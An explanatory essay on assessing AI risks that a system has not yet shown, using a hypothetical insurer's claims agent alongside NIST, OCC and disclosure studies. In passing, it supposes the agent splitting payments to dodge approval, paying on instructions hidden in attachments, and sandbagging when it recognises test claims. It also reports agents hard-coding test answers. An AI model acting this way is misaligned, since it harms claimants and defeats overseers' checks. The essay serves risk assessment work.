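# Should AI risk assessments cover only observed failures, or also capabilities a system has not shown?

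## What the dispute is about, and the terms it uses

An AI risk assessment is a written judgement of the harm an AI system could do, how likely that harm is, and which safeguards an organisation should adopt. Companies that develop AI models write them before release, and companies that use the models write their own. Few people dispute that an assessment should cover failures AI systems have already shown, such as invented facts or discriminatory decisions. People disagree about whether it should also cover things a system may be able to do but nobody has yet seen it do.

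Suppose an insurer gives a language-model agent access to its claims files, email and payment system. The agent is a large language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce and interpret language) connected to software that lets it act. It reads a claim, drafts a summary, writes to the claimant and makes the payment. The insurer's risk team keeps a risk register, a table that lists each risk with its likelihood, impact, owner and controls. For the agent, the team enters wrong summaries of claims, biased decisions and leaked personal data. All three problems have happened with other AI systems, and examples are easy to find.

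A colleague then asks what else the agent could do, now that it can send email and move money. Could it pay a claim because of an instruction hidden in a claimant's attachment? Could it split a large payment into parts small enough to avoid a manager's approval? Nobody has seen this agent do either. The team has to decide whether these behaviors belong in the register and, if so, what to write in the likelihood column.

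### Hazard, exposure and risk

Much of the vocabulary comes from older fields of risk analysis. *AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) takes its terms from the study of natural disasters. A hazard is a source of potential harm, such as an eruption or, at the insurer, a payment the agent sends to the wrong account. Exposure is whoever or whatever the hazard could reach, such as claimants with open files and the money in accounts the agent can draw on. Vulnerability is how badly those exposed would suffer. It is greater for a claimant who needs the settlement to pay a hospital than for a haulage firm waiting for a new bumper. If any of the three is missing, there is no risk, so the insurer can reduce the risk without changing the agent, for example by capping the sum it may pay without a signature.

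NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), voluntary guidance on generative AI from the US standards agency, defines risk as a combination of the probability of a harmful event and the size of its consequences. Suppose the agent makes 40,000 payments a year, sends one in 10,000 to the wrong account, and loses $3,000 each time. The expected loss is 4 × $3,000, or $12,000 a year, and the insurer can take the error rate from its own logs. For the payment made on a hidden instruction, the team knows the maximum loss because single payments are capped, but it doesn't know how often such a payment would happen, so it can't calculate an expected loss. Much of the dispute is about how to handle risks whose rate is unknown.

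A failure catalogue is a list of the ways people have already seen AI systems fail, used as the starting point for an assessment. The insurer's first entries form a small catalogue. They correspond to three of the twelve risks NIST lists: confabulation (confident false statements, better known as hallucination), harmful bias and data privacy.

The word "failure" narrows such a list more than one might expect. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) takes its definition from an international software standard, under which a system fails when it can no longer perform a required function or cannot perform it within specified limits. A wrong summary fits that definition, but splitting a payment to stay under the approval threshold may not, because the agent pays the right claimant the right amount and breaks no specified limit unless someone wrote one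 down. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) distinguishes hazards of incompetence, where a model fails at something people want, from hazards of competence, where it succeeds at something they do not want. A team that starts from failures will tend to find hazards of incompetence.

### Capability, propensity and elicitation

A capability is what a system can do under some realistic conditions, whether or not it usually does it. A propensity is how often the system does something it is capable of, in given conditions. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes the distinction as what a subject can do versus what it tends to do. The insurer's agent is capable of emailing a claims file to an address outside the company, because it has the file and an email account. Its propensity to do so unasked might be once in 50,000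 claims, or it might be zero normally and high whenever a letter in the file asks for a copy. One recorded instance is enough to show the capability, but measuring the propensity requires counting how often the agent does it, and the count applies only to the conditions in which it was made.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measured four propensities, including risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters outside one's knowledge. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in these propensities led to predictable differences in task performance. An insurer would have reason to care about ultracrepidarianism if its AI agent answers questions about cover that the policy wording does not settle.

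A capability or propensity is not by itself a risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) both warn that capability tests do not measure risk directly. For example, an agent with every skill needed to divert a payment poses little risk of doing so if the bank holds each transfer until a person has checked it.

Elicitation means trying to draw out a system's best performance through prompting, tools, extra computation or further training. If the risk team types a blunt request to pay a claim twice and the agent declines, the team has learned how the agent responds to blunt requests. To elicit the capability, the team would give the agent the payments manual, a realistic file, several attempts and more computing time for each. It might also change the harness, which is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions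 during a task.

How hard testers should try to draw out a system's capabilities depends on who might later try to misuse them. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can sign, sets a standard for this testing. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the standard as requiring elicitation that is at least state of the art and that matches both the abilities of potential misusers and the expected context of use. For the insurer, the relevant misuser is probably a patient fraudster with many claims to experiment on.

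### Three senses of "unobserved"

Here, an unobserved capability is one that no test or use of the system in question has yet shown, though people may have seen it elsewhere. Attacks that hijack an agent through hidden instructions are familiar enough that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) includes defences against them in its research agenda. The payment made on a claimant's hidden instruction is therefore unobserved at the insurer, though this kind of attack is well known elsewhere. A capability might not have shown itself for different reasons, and evidence that bears on one reason can be worthless for another.

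The capability may be present but not yet drawn out by testing. Perhaps the agent could split payments, but nobody has given it a claim above the approval limit together with a reason to hurry. In this case, the right evidence comes from more testing, in which testers try better prompts, more attempts and additional tools, and watch whether the results keep improving. If performance is still improving when the testing budget runs out, the team knows it has not seen the best the agent can do. The team has some reason to think it has come close if several different methods level off at the same point.

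A capability may be present but withheld. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "sandbagging" for a system performing below its capabilities in an evaluation, which researchers have observed in experiments. Suppose the agent can recognise the insurer's test claims, perhaps because every invented claimant lives in the same street, and follows the payment rules strictly whenever it sees one. The team would learn nothing new from a thousand more such claims, because the test itself keeps the behaviour from appearing. The team needs evidence about the testing: whether the agent's written reasoning mentions a test, whether its conduct changes once testers remove the clues, and whether small changes to the model's internal weights (the numbers it learned in training) bring out a skill that prompting did not. Withholding need not involve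 anything like a motive. Training a model to refuse certain requests also hides the underlying skill, so some evaluators test a version without the refusals, as Casper and colleagues describe.

A system may also not have shown a capability because the capability does not exist yet. For example, the agent might only read files and draft letters in January, but the insurer might connect it to the payment system in March, and the developer might move it to a newer model in June. No test in January could have caught the agent moving money. Evidence about this kind of capability has to concern the future, such as the insurer's list of planned connections, the developer's release plans, and the rate at which successive models have improved. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* addresses this problem by requiring signatories to update their report on a model when its capabilities, propensities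 or affordances (roughly, what its surroundings allow it to do) change materially, for example through further training, access to additional tools or more computation at the time of use.

These cases can overlap, since the model may already have had the skill to handle payments and lacked only the tool. The insurer can find this out in February by connecting the agent to a dummy payment system, which costs much less than finding out in March.

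### The positions

One position is that an assessment should be based on what people can measure. A likelihood for something nobody has seen is a guess, and listing it beside error rates taken from the logs makes it look more reliable than it is. The insurer could fill its register with things the agent might conceivably do, and no test would ever remove one, since anyone can answer a negative result by claiming that the testers did not try hard enough. Meanwhile, wrong summaries cost actual claimants money, and the team can check whether its controls against them work. Even Casper and colleagues, who want much more research into unseen capabilities, observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. On this view, a company should deal with its recorded failures before it spends money on imagined ones. NIST took a similar approach in 2024, when it limited its guidance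 to risks with an existing empirical evidence base and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems.

The opposing position is that observed failures are evidence only about the conditions in which they were measured. The insurer's clean record comes from months in which a claims handler watched the agent read files, so it is weak evidence about how an agent would behave when paying claims overnight. According to Casper and colleagues, the worst behaviour that an assessment finds is typically only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, and current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Experience is also most limited for the newest systems. Zanotti and colleagues class large language models as experimental technologies, whose risks are hard to estimate before use because there is so little experience of operating them. Since one model can serve many purposes,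 a review of failures in one use does not cover new uses. If the insurer leaves a row of its risk register blank, it will set payment limits and staffing as if the likelihood were zero, which is also a guess.

Published guidance does not always fit one side of the dispute. Although NIST insists on evidence, the first item on its list is help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and NIST acknowledges that some of the capabilities it describes were beyond the tools available at the time.

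A middle position holds that both subjects matter but belong in separate assessments. Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, use "harm" for damage that has already occurred and "risk" for damage that may still come. They argue that companies can use talk of speculative risk to deflect accountability for the harm their systems are doing now. They propose separating the two in policy and pursuing both, so that research on long-term risk continues without overshadowing privacy violations or biased algorithms. They are writing about public policy and the media, but if the insurer applied the idea, it would keep a register of recorded harms, with counts and owners, and a second document on what the agent might be able to do, with scenarios, tests and a list of changes that would prompt a reassessment.

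With two separate documents, neither can crowd out the other, but some items belong in both. For example, a hidden instruction that triggers a payment is a recorded harm at other companies but only a possibility at this one. If a different team keeps each document, each may assume that the other has covered it. Bengio and colleagues treat risk identification as a single process that should account for both well-understood risks and those that remain uncertain or poorly characterised.

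### What a developer can find out, and what a deployer can

The developer is the company that trains a model, and the deployer is the company that uses it, in this case the insurer. The developer is usually better placed to look for an unobserved capability. It knows what data went into the model, which safety problems came up during development and how the model did in internal tests. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers don't disclose much of this information. A developer can also retrain the model, remove its refusals or alter its weights. A deployer that rents access usually can't do any of these things, but one that downloads an open-weight model, whose weights are public, can do many of them if it has the staff.

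The developer does not know the details of the insurer's setting, such as that the approval limit is $5,000, that two handlers share one login, or that claimants' attachments go to the agent unfiltered. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of far larger dangers, notes that a deployment that evaluators assessed under restricted access may present different risks once it has more powerful tools, different users or another institution around it. This point also applies to the insurer's agent. Only the insurer can run the agent on its own files and compare what happens in a trial with what happens in live use.

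The work therefore divides unevenly between the developer and the insurer. Both can try to draw out a capability that is present, but the developer can push further. Finding withheld capabilities falls mostly to the developer, because the most direct methods need access to the model's internals. Neither company can predict future capabilities alone, because the developer knows about the next model and the insurer knows about the next tool it will be combined with. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, the developer sends its full report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, while the public gets at most a summary from which the developer may remove sensitive commercial information. To find out whether anyone has tried the June model with a payment tool, the insurer will have to ask the developer, which may decline to answer.

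## How companies decide which AI risks to assess

Companies that use AI usually assess its risks with the procedure they already follow for fire, fraud or a failed supplier, which ends in a risk register. The steps are similar across companies, though details vary. One step, choosing a starting list of risks, largely determines whether anyone considers capabilities the system has not shown.

### Making the register

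The risk team first makes an inventory of the company's uses of AI. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which US bank supervisors issued in April 2026, describes it as common practice for banks to keep an inventory of models in use and under development. The insurer's inventory has four entries: the claims agent, a chatbot on its website, a fraud score and a tool that helps staff draft letters. The team records who owns each one, who supplied it, what data it reads and which decisions it affects. If an employee has been pasting claims into a public chatbot without telling anyone, the team won't assess that use because it isn't in the inventory.

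The team then identifies the risks of each use. Someone brings a standard list, and people from claims, legal and IT mark what applies. They can add items, but most of the risks they identify come from the list. A risk that isn't on it, and that nobody thinks to add, is left out of the later steps.

The next step is to score each risk, commonly by rating its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two ratings. On the insurer's scale, a likelihood of 1 means less than once in ten years and a 5 means every week. The team scores each risk as if the company had no safeguards, writes down the controls, and scores it again with those controls in place. The second score is the residual risk, which somebody has to accept. At the insurer, the head of claims can accept a residual score below 10, and a score of 10 or more goes to the board's risk committee.

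| Risk | Likelihood × impact | Control | Residual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong summary of a claim | 5 × 2 = 10 | A handler checks the summary against the file | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Biased decision | 3 × 4 = 12 | Quarterly comparison of outcomes between groups of claimants | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Leaked personal data | 3 × 4 = 12 | The agent can write only to the address on the claim | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| Payment on a hidden instruction | ? × 4 = 4 to 20 | Cap on single payments | ? × 3 = 3 to 15 |

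The team can defend the first three rows with its own logs or with cases from other companies. The last row has no figure for likelihood. If the team enters a 1 because nobody has seen the agent do this, the residual score is 3 and the head of claims signs. If it enters a 4 because fraudsters have used hidden instructions against other agents, the score is 12 and the committee must review it. The team has the same evidence in both cases, and its choice of number decides who finds out about the risk. A team that doesn't want to defend either number can drop the row.

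Multiplying likelihood by impact also gives a weekly nuisance (5 × 1) the same score as a once-in-a-decade disaster (1 × 5), although the company would want to prepare for them quite differently. Unobserved capabilities with serious consequences tend to be scored like the disaster, with a high impact multiplied by a low likelihood that has little evidence behind it.

### Where the list of risks comes from

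For generative AI, many teams can start from the twelve risks in the NIST profile. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), a law firm's summary, explains that NIST chose risks that are unique to generative AI or that generative AI makes worse. In NIST's order, they are:

- information or capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
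- confabulation
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias or homogenisation
- human-AI configuration, which includes people relying on a system too much
- information integrity
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration, which concerns parts that come from suppliers

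Only the first of these titles includes the word "capabilities", which was added after the draft. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NIST AI 6001 RFC* (2024) comments on a draft that called the category "CBRN Information". The final text, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*, calls it "CBRN Information or Capabilities". The entry concerns help that future tools might give, and NIST's entry on information security likewise covers help that AI could give attackers.

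An insurer going through the list will probably remove the weapons entry, which is sensible as a decision about weapons because a claims agent has nothing to do with pathogens. But this also removes the entry that most plainly covers what a system could enable. Most of the other entries name a kind of bad output or harm. A payment made on a hidden instruction can still be assessed under information security, but splitting a payment to avoid a manager's approval doesn't fit any of the twelve entries very well. NIST may change its approach, since it is revising the parent framework and released a concept note in April 2026 for a further profile on critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

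Two international standards cover AI risk assessment, but neither prescribes a test for capabilities a system has not shown. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation controls its use of AI. It requires a company to have a process for assessing AI risks but lets the company decide which risks to include. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system's intended and foreseeable applications could affect people and society. Foreseeable applications can include ones nobody has seen yet, but a team can carefully consider how claimants or staff might use the agent without asking what else the agent is able to do.

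Banks have their own practice, called model risk management. Their supervisors define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences from using models, for example when a credit score misjudges borrowers. The practice doesn't apply to an insurer, but it shows how a regulated financial company assesses the risks of its models. US supervisors issued the main guidance in 2011 and replaced it on April 17, 2026. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdraws the 2011 text and states that the new guidance is not enforceable. The new guidance also leaves out generative and agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving", and the supervisors announced a request for information on how banks use them. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*,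 an opinion piece, objected that bankers would have to work out for themselves how to handle the concerns about agents.

The OCC filled part of that gap on November 4, 2026, with a framework for its examiners. The framework uses "Super Intelligence", the US government's new term for artificial intelligence. OCC (2026) suggests that a bank's risk classification may rest on a system's potential consequences, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it, "rather than the technical sophistication" of the system. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists further factors that examiners may consider, including whether an action can be reversed, how sensitive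 the data are and whether the bank built or bought the system. The framework describes four illustrative tiers, from tools under full human control with no sensitive data to partly or fully autonomous systems with a high impact on consumers or finances.

This method helps with the empty cell in the insurer's register because it doesn't require an estimate of how often a failure happens. An agent that can send money gets a high rating because of what would follow if it went wrong. *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, in the National Law Review, says a bank should know what each system is allowed to do, what it can access, and what would happen if it acted beyond its purpose.

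However, a list of permissions is an incomplete guide to capability. The insurer allowed its agent to make payments below $5,000 and to open several payments on one claim. Each permission is harmless alone, but together they let the agent split a $12,000 payment into three. Whether the agent would work this out under pressure to close a claim depends on the model, and the OCC's rating gives little weight to the model's ability. Other parts of the OCC's framework address some of this risk. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the framework lists manipulation through hidden instructions as a danger for agents, and states that checking a system once may not be enough when updates, new prompts or a supplier's changes can alter its behaviour.

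The framework isn't binding, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it or to treat AI as a separate category of risk. Supervisors can still influence a bank's risk register through the questions they ask. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, describes US regulators asking banks what stops an agent from exceeding its authority and how they would shut one down. A bank can't answer these questions by saying that none of its agents has exceeded its authority so far.

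### What companies disclose

Risk registers are internal documents, so outsiders cannot count the risks they list. Researchers instead use Form 10-K, the annual report that public companies in the United States file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In its Risk Factors section, a company must describe the most significant risks to its business or its securities. A false or incomplete filing can lead to SEC enforcement, private lawsuits or criminal charges.

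The Conference Board, a business research and membership organisation, counts these disclosures among the large companies in the S&P 500 index. Its *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* found that 12% named AI as a material risk in 2023 and 72% in 2025. Vien (2025) gives the organisation's 2024 figure as 58%. A later Conference Board release, *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (PR Newswire, 2026), puts the 2025 figure at 83%. The 72% figure included only filings available by August 15, 2025, which may explain some of the difference. The rise was steep in finance, from 14 companies to 63, and in health care, from 5 to 47. The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) found a clear shift in the same direction after 2023 among companies in the S&P Europe 350.

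A Maastricht University study, *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025), covers many more companies and explains its method in more detail. The researchers used software to search over 30,000 filings from more than 7,000 companies, for the reporting years 2020 to 2024. They searched for words such as "machine learning" and "chatbot" and found about 50,700 different sentences about AI. To check the search, they read 385 randomly chosen matches, and only two had nothing to do with AI. They did not measure how many relevant sentences the search missed, so the true shares may be somewhat higher than reported.

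The share of companies that mentioned AI in the Risk Factors section of their filings rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024, about seven times the 2022 share. The 2024 figure is lower than the Conference Board's because the sample includes thousands of smaller companies. Mentions in the business description section grew more slowly, from 12% to nearly 25%. As a result, 26% of companies now name AI as a risk without mentioning it as part of their business.

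That last figure could mean that companies worry about AI used by others, such as competitors or criminals. It could also mean that their lawyers have added a standard paragraph. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found generic wording in every group of companies they read, though they had no systematic way to measure it. The number of companies that mention AI risk is therefore weak evidence of how carefully any of them assessed it.

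To see which risks companies had in mind, the researchers read a smaller sample by hand. They chose 50 companies: the ten largest listed US technology firms, 20 at random, and another 20 at random from those that first named AI as a risk in 2024 but did not mention it in their business section. After discarding headings and empty phrases, they had 444 sentences. Two researchers labelled each sentence independently, and a sentence could have more than one label. They agreed on 82% of the sentences for competitive risk, the hardest label to apply, and on at least 90% for each of the others.

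- Legal risks were the most common. They include uncertain regulation, the cost of compliance, liability and disputes over intellectual property.
- Competitive risks came second, such as falling behind rivals or having to make large investments with uncertain returns.
- Societal risks came third. This broad label covers discrimination, privacy, misinformation, misuse, and the failures and limits of AI systems.
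- Reputational risks came last.

The study's ranking is more reliable than its averages. It reports an average of 11 sentences per filing on legal risk alone, but 444 sentences from 50 filings is fewer than nine per filing, so the researchers may have counted a sentence once for every sub-label it received. The Conference Board ranks reputational risk first, cited by 38% of companies. The rankings may differ because the Conference Board's large companies sell to the public more often than companies in a random sample do, and because a filing can describe the same mistake as either a legal or a reputational problem.

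### Which risks the companies leave out

In their filings, companies warn about events that haven't happened to them, such as new regulation or the loss of customers to a rival's future product. In the Conference Board's count, 41 companies named evolving regulation as a risk, almost as many as the 42 that named mistakes by AI their customers use. The filings therefore don't support the claim, sometimes made by critics of current practice, that companies look only at failures that have already happened.

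The companies rarely write about what their own systems might be able to do. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues classified the societal risks using a taxonomy from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It separates the risk that an AI system lacks capability or robustness, which 19 of the 50 companies disclosed, from the risk that it has dangerous capabilities, which none disclosed. None mentioned multi-agent risks either, which arise when several AI systems interact.

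The largest societal category was cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, with 27 companies. Baker Hughes, an energy technology company, expects attacks to become larger and more frequent as attackers get better tools, including AI. So companies do consider growing AI capabilities, but in attackers' AI rather than their own, which they treat as likely to disappoint.

Because fifty companies are a small sample, the study can't show that no company mentions dangerous capabilities when it discloses AI risks, but finding none is good evidence that few do. If 14% of the companies that disclose AI risks mentioned dangerous capabilities, a random sample of 20 would still miss all of them about one time in twenty.

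In a few disclosures, companies admit to uncertainty about AI systems but don't name what such a system might do. Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies, an investment fund, warned that neither its sponsor nor the companies it owns can "fully validate" how an AI system turns inputs into outputs. Cognizant, an IT services company, told investors that testing new AI applications for safety and security is complex and costly. Six companies in the Conference Board's count raised unsettled legal questions, including who would be liable for harm caused by an autonomous system.

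Companies that build AI models appear to leave some harms off their lists of risks even when those harms have already been recorded. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao et al., 2025) examined nearly 460,000 model cards, the short documents that developers publish to describe a model's uses and limits, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It extracted about 3,000 distinct mentions of risk and compared them with the MIT Risk Repository, which collects risks from research literature, and the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of actual harm. Developers wrote mostly about technical problems such as bias and safety, and paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, which are common among the recorded incidents. If these cards are typical, a risk register copied from a developer's list would omit some observed harms as well as the unobserved capabilities.

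### Why capabilities drop out

Part of the reason is that a company has to put in its 10-K only the risks that are material, or important to its business or investors. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that companies may therefore leave out broader harms, and that fear of liability may discourage them from admitting technical limits. An insurer could have two pages in its internal risk register on how its AI agent might behave and nothing about it in its filing. The studies of filings are therefore good evidence of what companies tell investors, but weaker evidence of what their risk teams discuss.

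Companies can also change what they disclose when regulators ask for something specific. Research that the Maastricht team reviewed found that companies reported more on cybersecurity after the SEC issued guidance, although researchers still disagree about whether the quality of the reporting improved.

Risk teams also prefer numbers they can trace to a record, which makes past failures easier to enter in the risk register. A wrong payment has a date and an amount, and a lawsuit has a claimant and sometimes a settlement. American Banker cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT that found a 978% rise in US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025. Incident databases add more cases, though the reported incidents are a biased sample. A lawyer can also estimate the cost of new legislation before it causes a loss, because it has a text, a starting date and a schedule of fines. Risk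 teams have no comparable information about an unobserved capability unless somebody tests for it.

Validation, the procedure by which a bank checks that a model works, also leans toward what has already been observed. The Federal Reserve guidance includes outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what later happened. The insurer can do this for claim summaries by checking 500 of them against their files, but it can't do so for split payments because there are none to check. A review of the model's design, another component of validation, could in principle catch such a problem earlier if the reviewers know enough about the model and think to look.

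Companies also assess AI one use at a time. This is reasonable because the harm depends on the setting, and both the NIST list and the OCC framework fit this approach well. But suppose the insurer's chatbot, drafting tool and claims agent all run on the same model. The team writes three assessments, each starting from the purpose of one tool, and none covers the model itself. If the model has learned to write messages that persuade people to hand over their bank details, all three assessments should say so, but they may all miss it. Developers' own capability thresholds and some AI statutes attach duties to the model itself, but most companies that buy AI never do that kind of check.

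The bank guidance partly addresses this problem by asking banks to consider aggregate risk, including dependencies that could affect several models at once. It also sorts models by materiality, which combines how much a bank relies on a model with what the bank uses it for. If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may be enough to list the model, monitor its performance and note what could make it important. The insurer's drafting tool would probably count as immaterial. A company that reasoned this way would learn little about the shared model from its least important use, and would have to start its assessment again when it gave the same model access to payments.

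The risks a company can assess also depend on its supplier. The Federal Reserve guidance accepts that a bank may never receive a vendor's code, data or methods, but still expects the bank to understand the product's design and performance, and to keep monitoring whether its results are accurate. In practice, monitoring is the part a buyer can do without the vendor's cooperation, and it records only observed behaviour. Eighteen companies in the Conference Board's count named exposure to vendors and other third parties as a cybersecurity risk. US bank supervisors are looking at the wider problem. OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) list proposed guidance on third-party risk from September, and FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation thinks growing reliance on outside technology providers complicates banks'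 risk management.

Finally, someone has to question the numbers before they are signed off. Bank supervisors call this effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise, independence and standing to change the result. At the insurer, it would mean someone asking the risk team why a payment made on a hidden instruction has a likelihood of 1. Few directors have disclosed AI expertise, though those without it can still ask where a likelihood came from. According to the Conference Board's April 2026 release, the share of S&P 500 directors with disclosed AI expertise rose from 1.5% in 2021 to 2.7% in 2025, while the share with any technology expertise rose from 20% to 51%.

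## What a record of past failures can say about future ones

The insurer's risk team has good evidence for its likelihood of wrong summaries. It checked 1,000 of the agent's summaries against the files and found errors in 40, a rate of 4%. Another 1,000 would probably give a slightly different count, so the team should also state a range. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of cases. Here that gives 4% ± 1.2 percentage points, or about 3% to 5%.

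The insurer handles 20,000 claims a month, so it should expect roughly 600 to 1,000 wrong summaries a month, and it can hire enough handlers to catch them. It can also test whether a remedy works. If it rewrites the agent's instructions and finds 15 errors in the next 1,000 summaries, the new interval is about 0.7% to 2.3%. That whole range is below the old one, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The insurer can do all this without knowing why the agent makes mistakes.

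Outside testers publish rates of the same kind. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a benchmark for reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) gives examples, such as agents that hard-code answers to the automated tests that check their work. In November 2026 Gray Swan reported that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, which the company keeps private so that they stay out of training data. An agent could average 0.8% by cheating at about that rate in every scenario, or by cheating in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. The difference would matter to a buyer whose work resembles that one scenario.

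### A failure nobody has seen

The interval formula is useless when the count is zero, because it gives a rate of 0% with no margin at all. Suppose the team runs 1,000 test claims that mirror the insurer's ordinary mix and finds no improper payments. If the true rate is p per claim, the chance of n clean claims in a row is (1 − p)^n. The team can ask how high p could be and still leave a 5% chance of a clean run:

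(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is an upper bound on the rate with 95% confidence. For 1,000 clean claims the bound is 0.3%, which allows up to 60 improper payments in a month of 20,000 claims.

| Clean test claims | Upper bound on the rate | Most events the bound allows |
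|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 60 a month |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 6 a month |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 1 a month |
| 720,000 | 0.0004% | 1 a year |
| 7,200,000 | 0.00004% | 1 in ten years |

A thousand tests without a failure are compatible with any score on the insurer's likelihood scale, from 1 (less than once in ten years) to 5 (every week). To justify a 1 by testing alone, the team would need to test 7.2 million claims without a failure, as many as the insurer handles in thirty years.

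The bound is not an estimate of the true rate, which may be zero. A team that entered a 5 because of a clean test would be treating a lack of evidence as bad news. The bound is more useful for setting controls. If each event costs one payment of up to $5,000, the team can be fairly confident that losses will stay below $300,000 a month. It can then decide whether to accept that, lower the payment cap or run more tests.

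The n in the formula counts only the cases in which the failure could have occurred. If 50 of the 1,000 test claims contained a hidden instruction, the team has 50 trials of that failure, and the agent might still obey about 6% of such instructions.

### The argument from software reliability

Engineers faced this problem long before language models, in aircraft and other systems where a software failure can kill people. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) starts from the fact that software does not wear out. A program's faults are present from the beginning, and its failures look random because the inputs that trigger them arrive at random. If every input has the same probability p of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

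They applied this to a system whose allowed probability of failure is one in a billion on a ten-hour mission. Running one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years. They also considered fixing each fault as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the standard after 23 fixes, but the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years to appear.

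Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, given no other information, a program that has run for t₀ hours without a failure has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of lasting a further t hours. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. By the same formula, after 1,000 claims without a failure, the insurer has an even chance of getting through the next 1,000 without one, and those arrive within about a day and a half.

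Anyone who wants more confidence than that needs other evidence, such as experience with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much confidence such experience can justify. If n earlier products all succeeded and nothing else is known, the probability that the next will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If the developer's last four models all behaved acceptably in the claims agent, the probability that the fifth will too is 5/6. Even that figure assumes the new model is comparable to the earlier ones, which Littlewood and Strigini thought optimistic for software.

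The same mathematics applies to self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, took the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as a benchmark. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars do no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the benchmark rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles are enough for them. Test driving can therefore show whether autonomous cars meet the benchmark for common harms, but not for the rarest and worst ones.

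An insurer needs less reliability than an aircraft does. If it can tolerate one improper payment a month, 60,000 clean tests are enough, and a team can run copies of a software agent far faster than RAND's cars could drive. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledged that cheaper computing had made very long tests feasible. They also rejected the claim, attributed to them by other writers, that testing can establish reliability only up to a fixed numerical limit. They argued that as the number of tests grows, doubts about the test itself matter more, including whether the tool that marks each result as a pass or a failure can be trusted. If the insurer's checking program misses half of all improper payments, 60,000 apparently clean tests support a limit of two improper payments a month instead of one.

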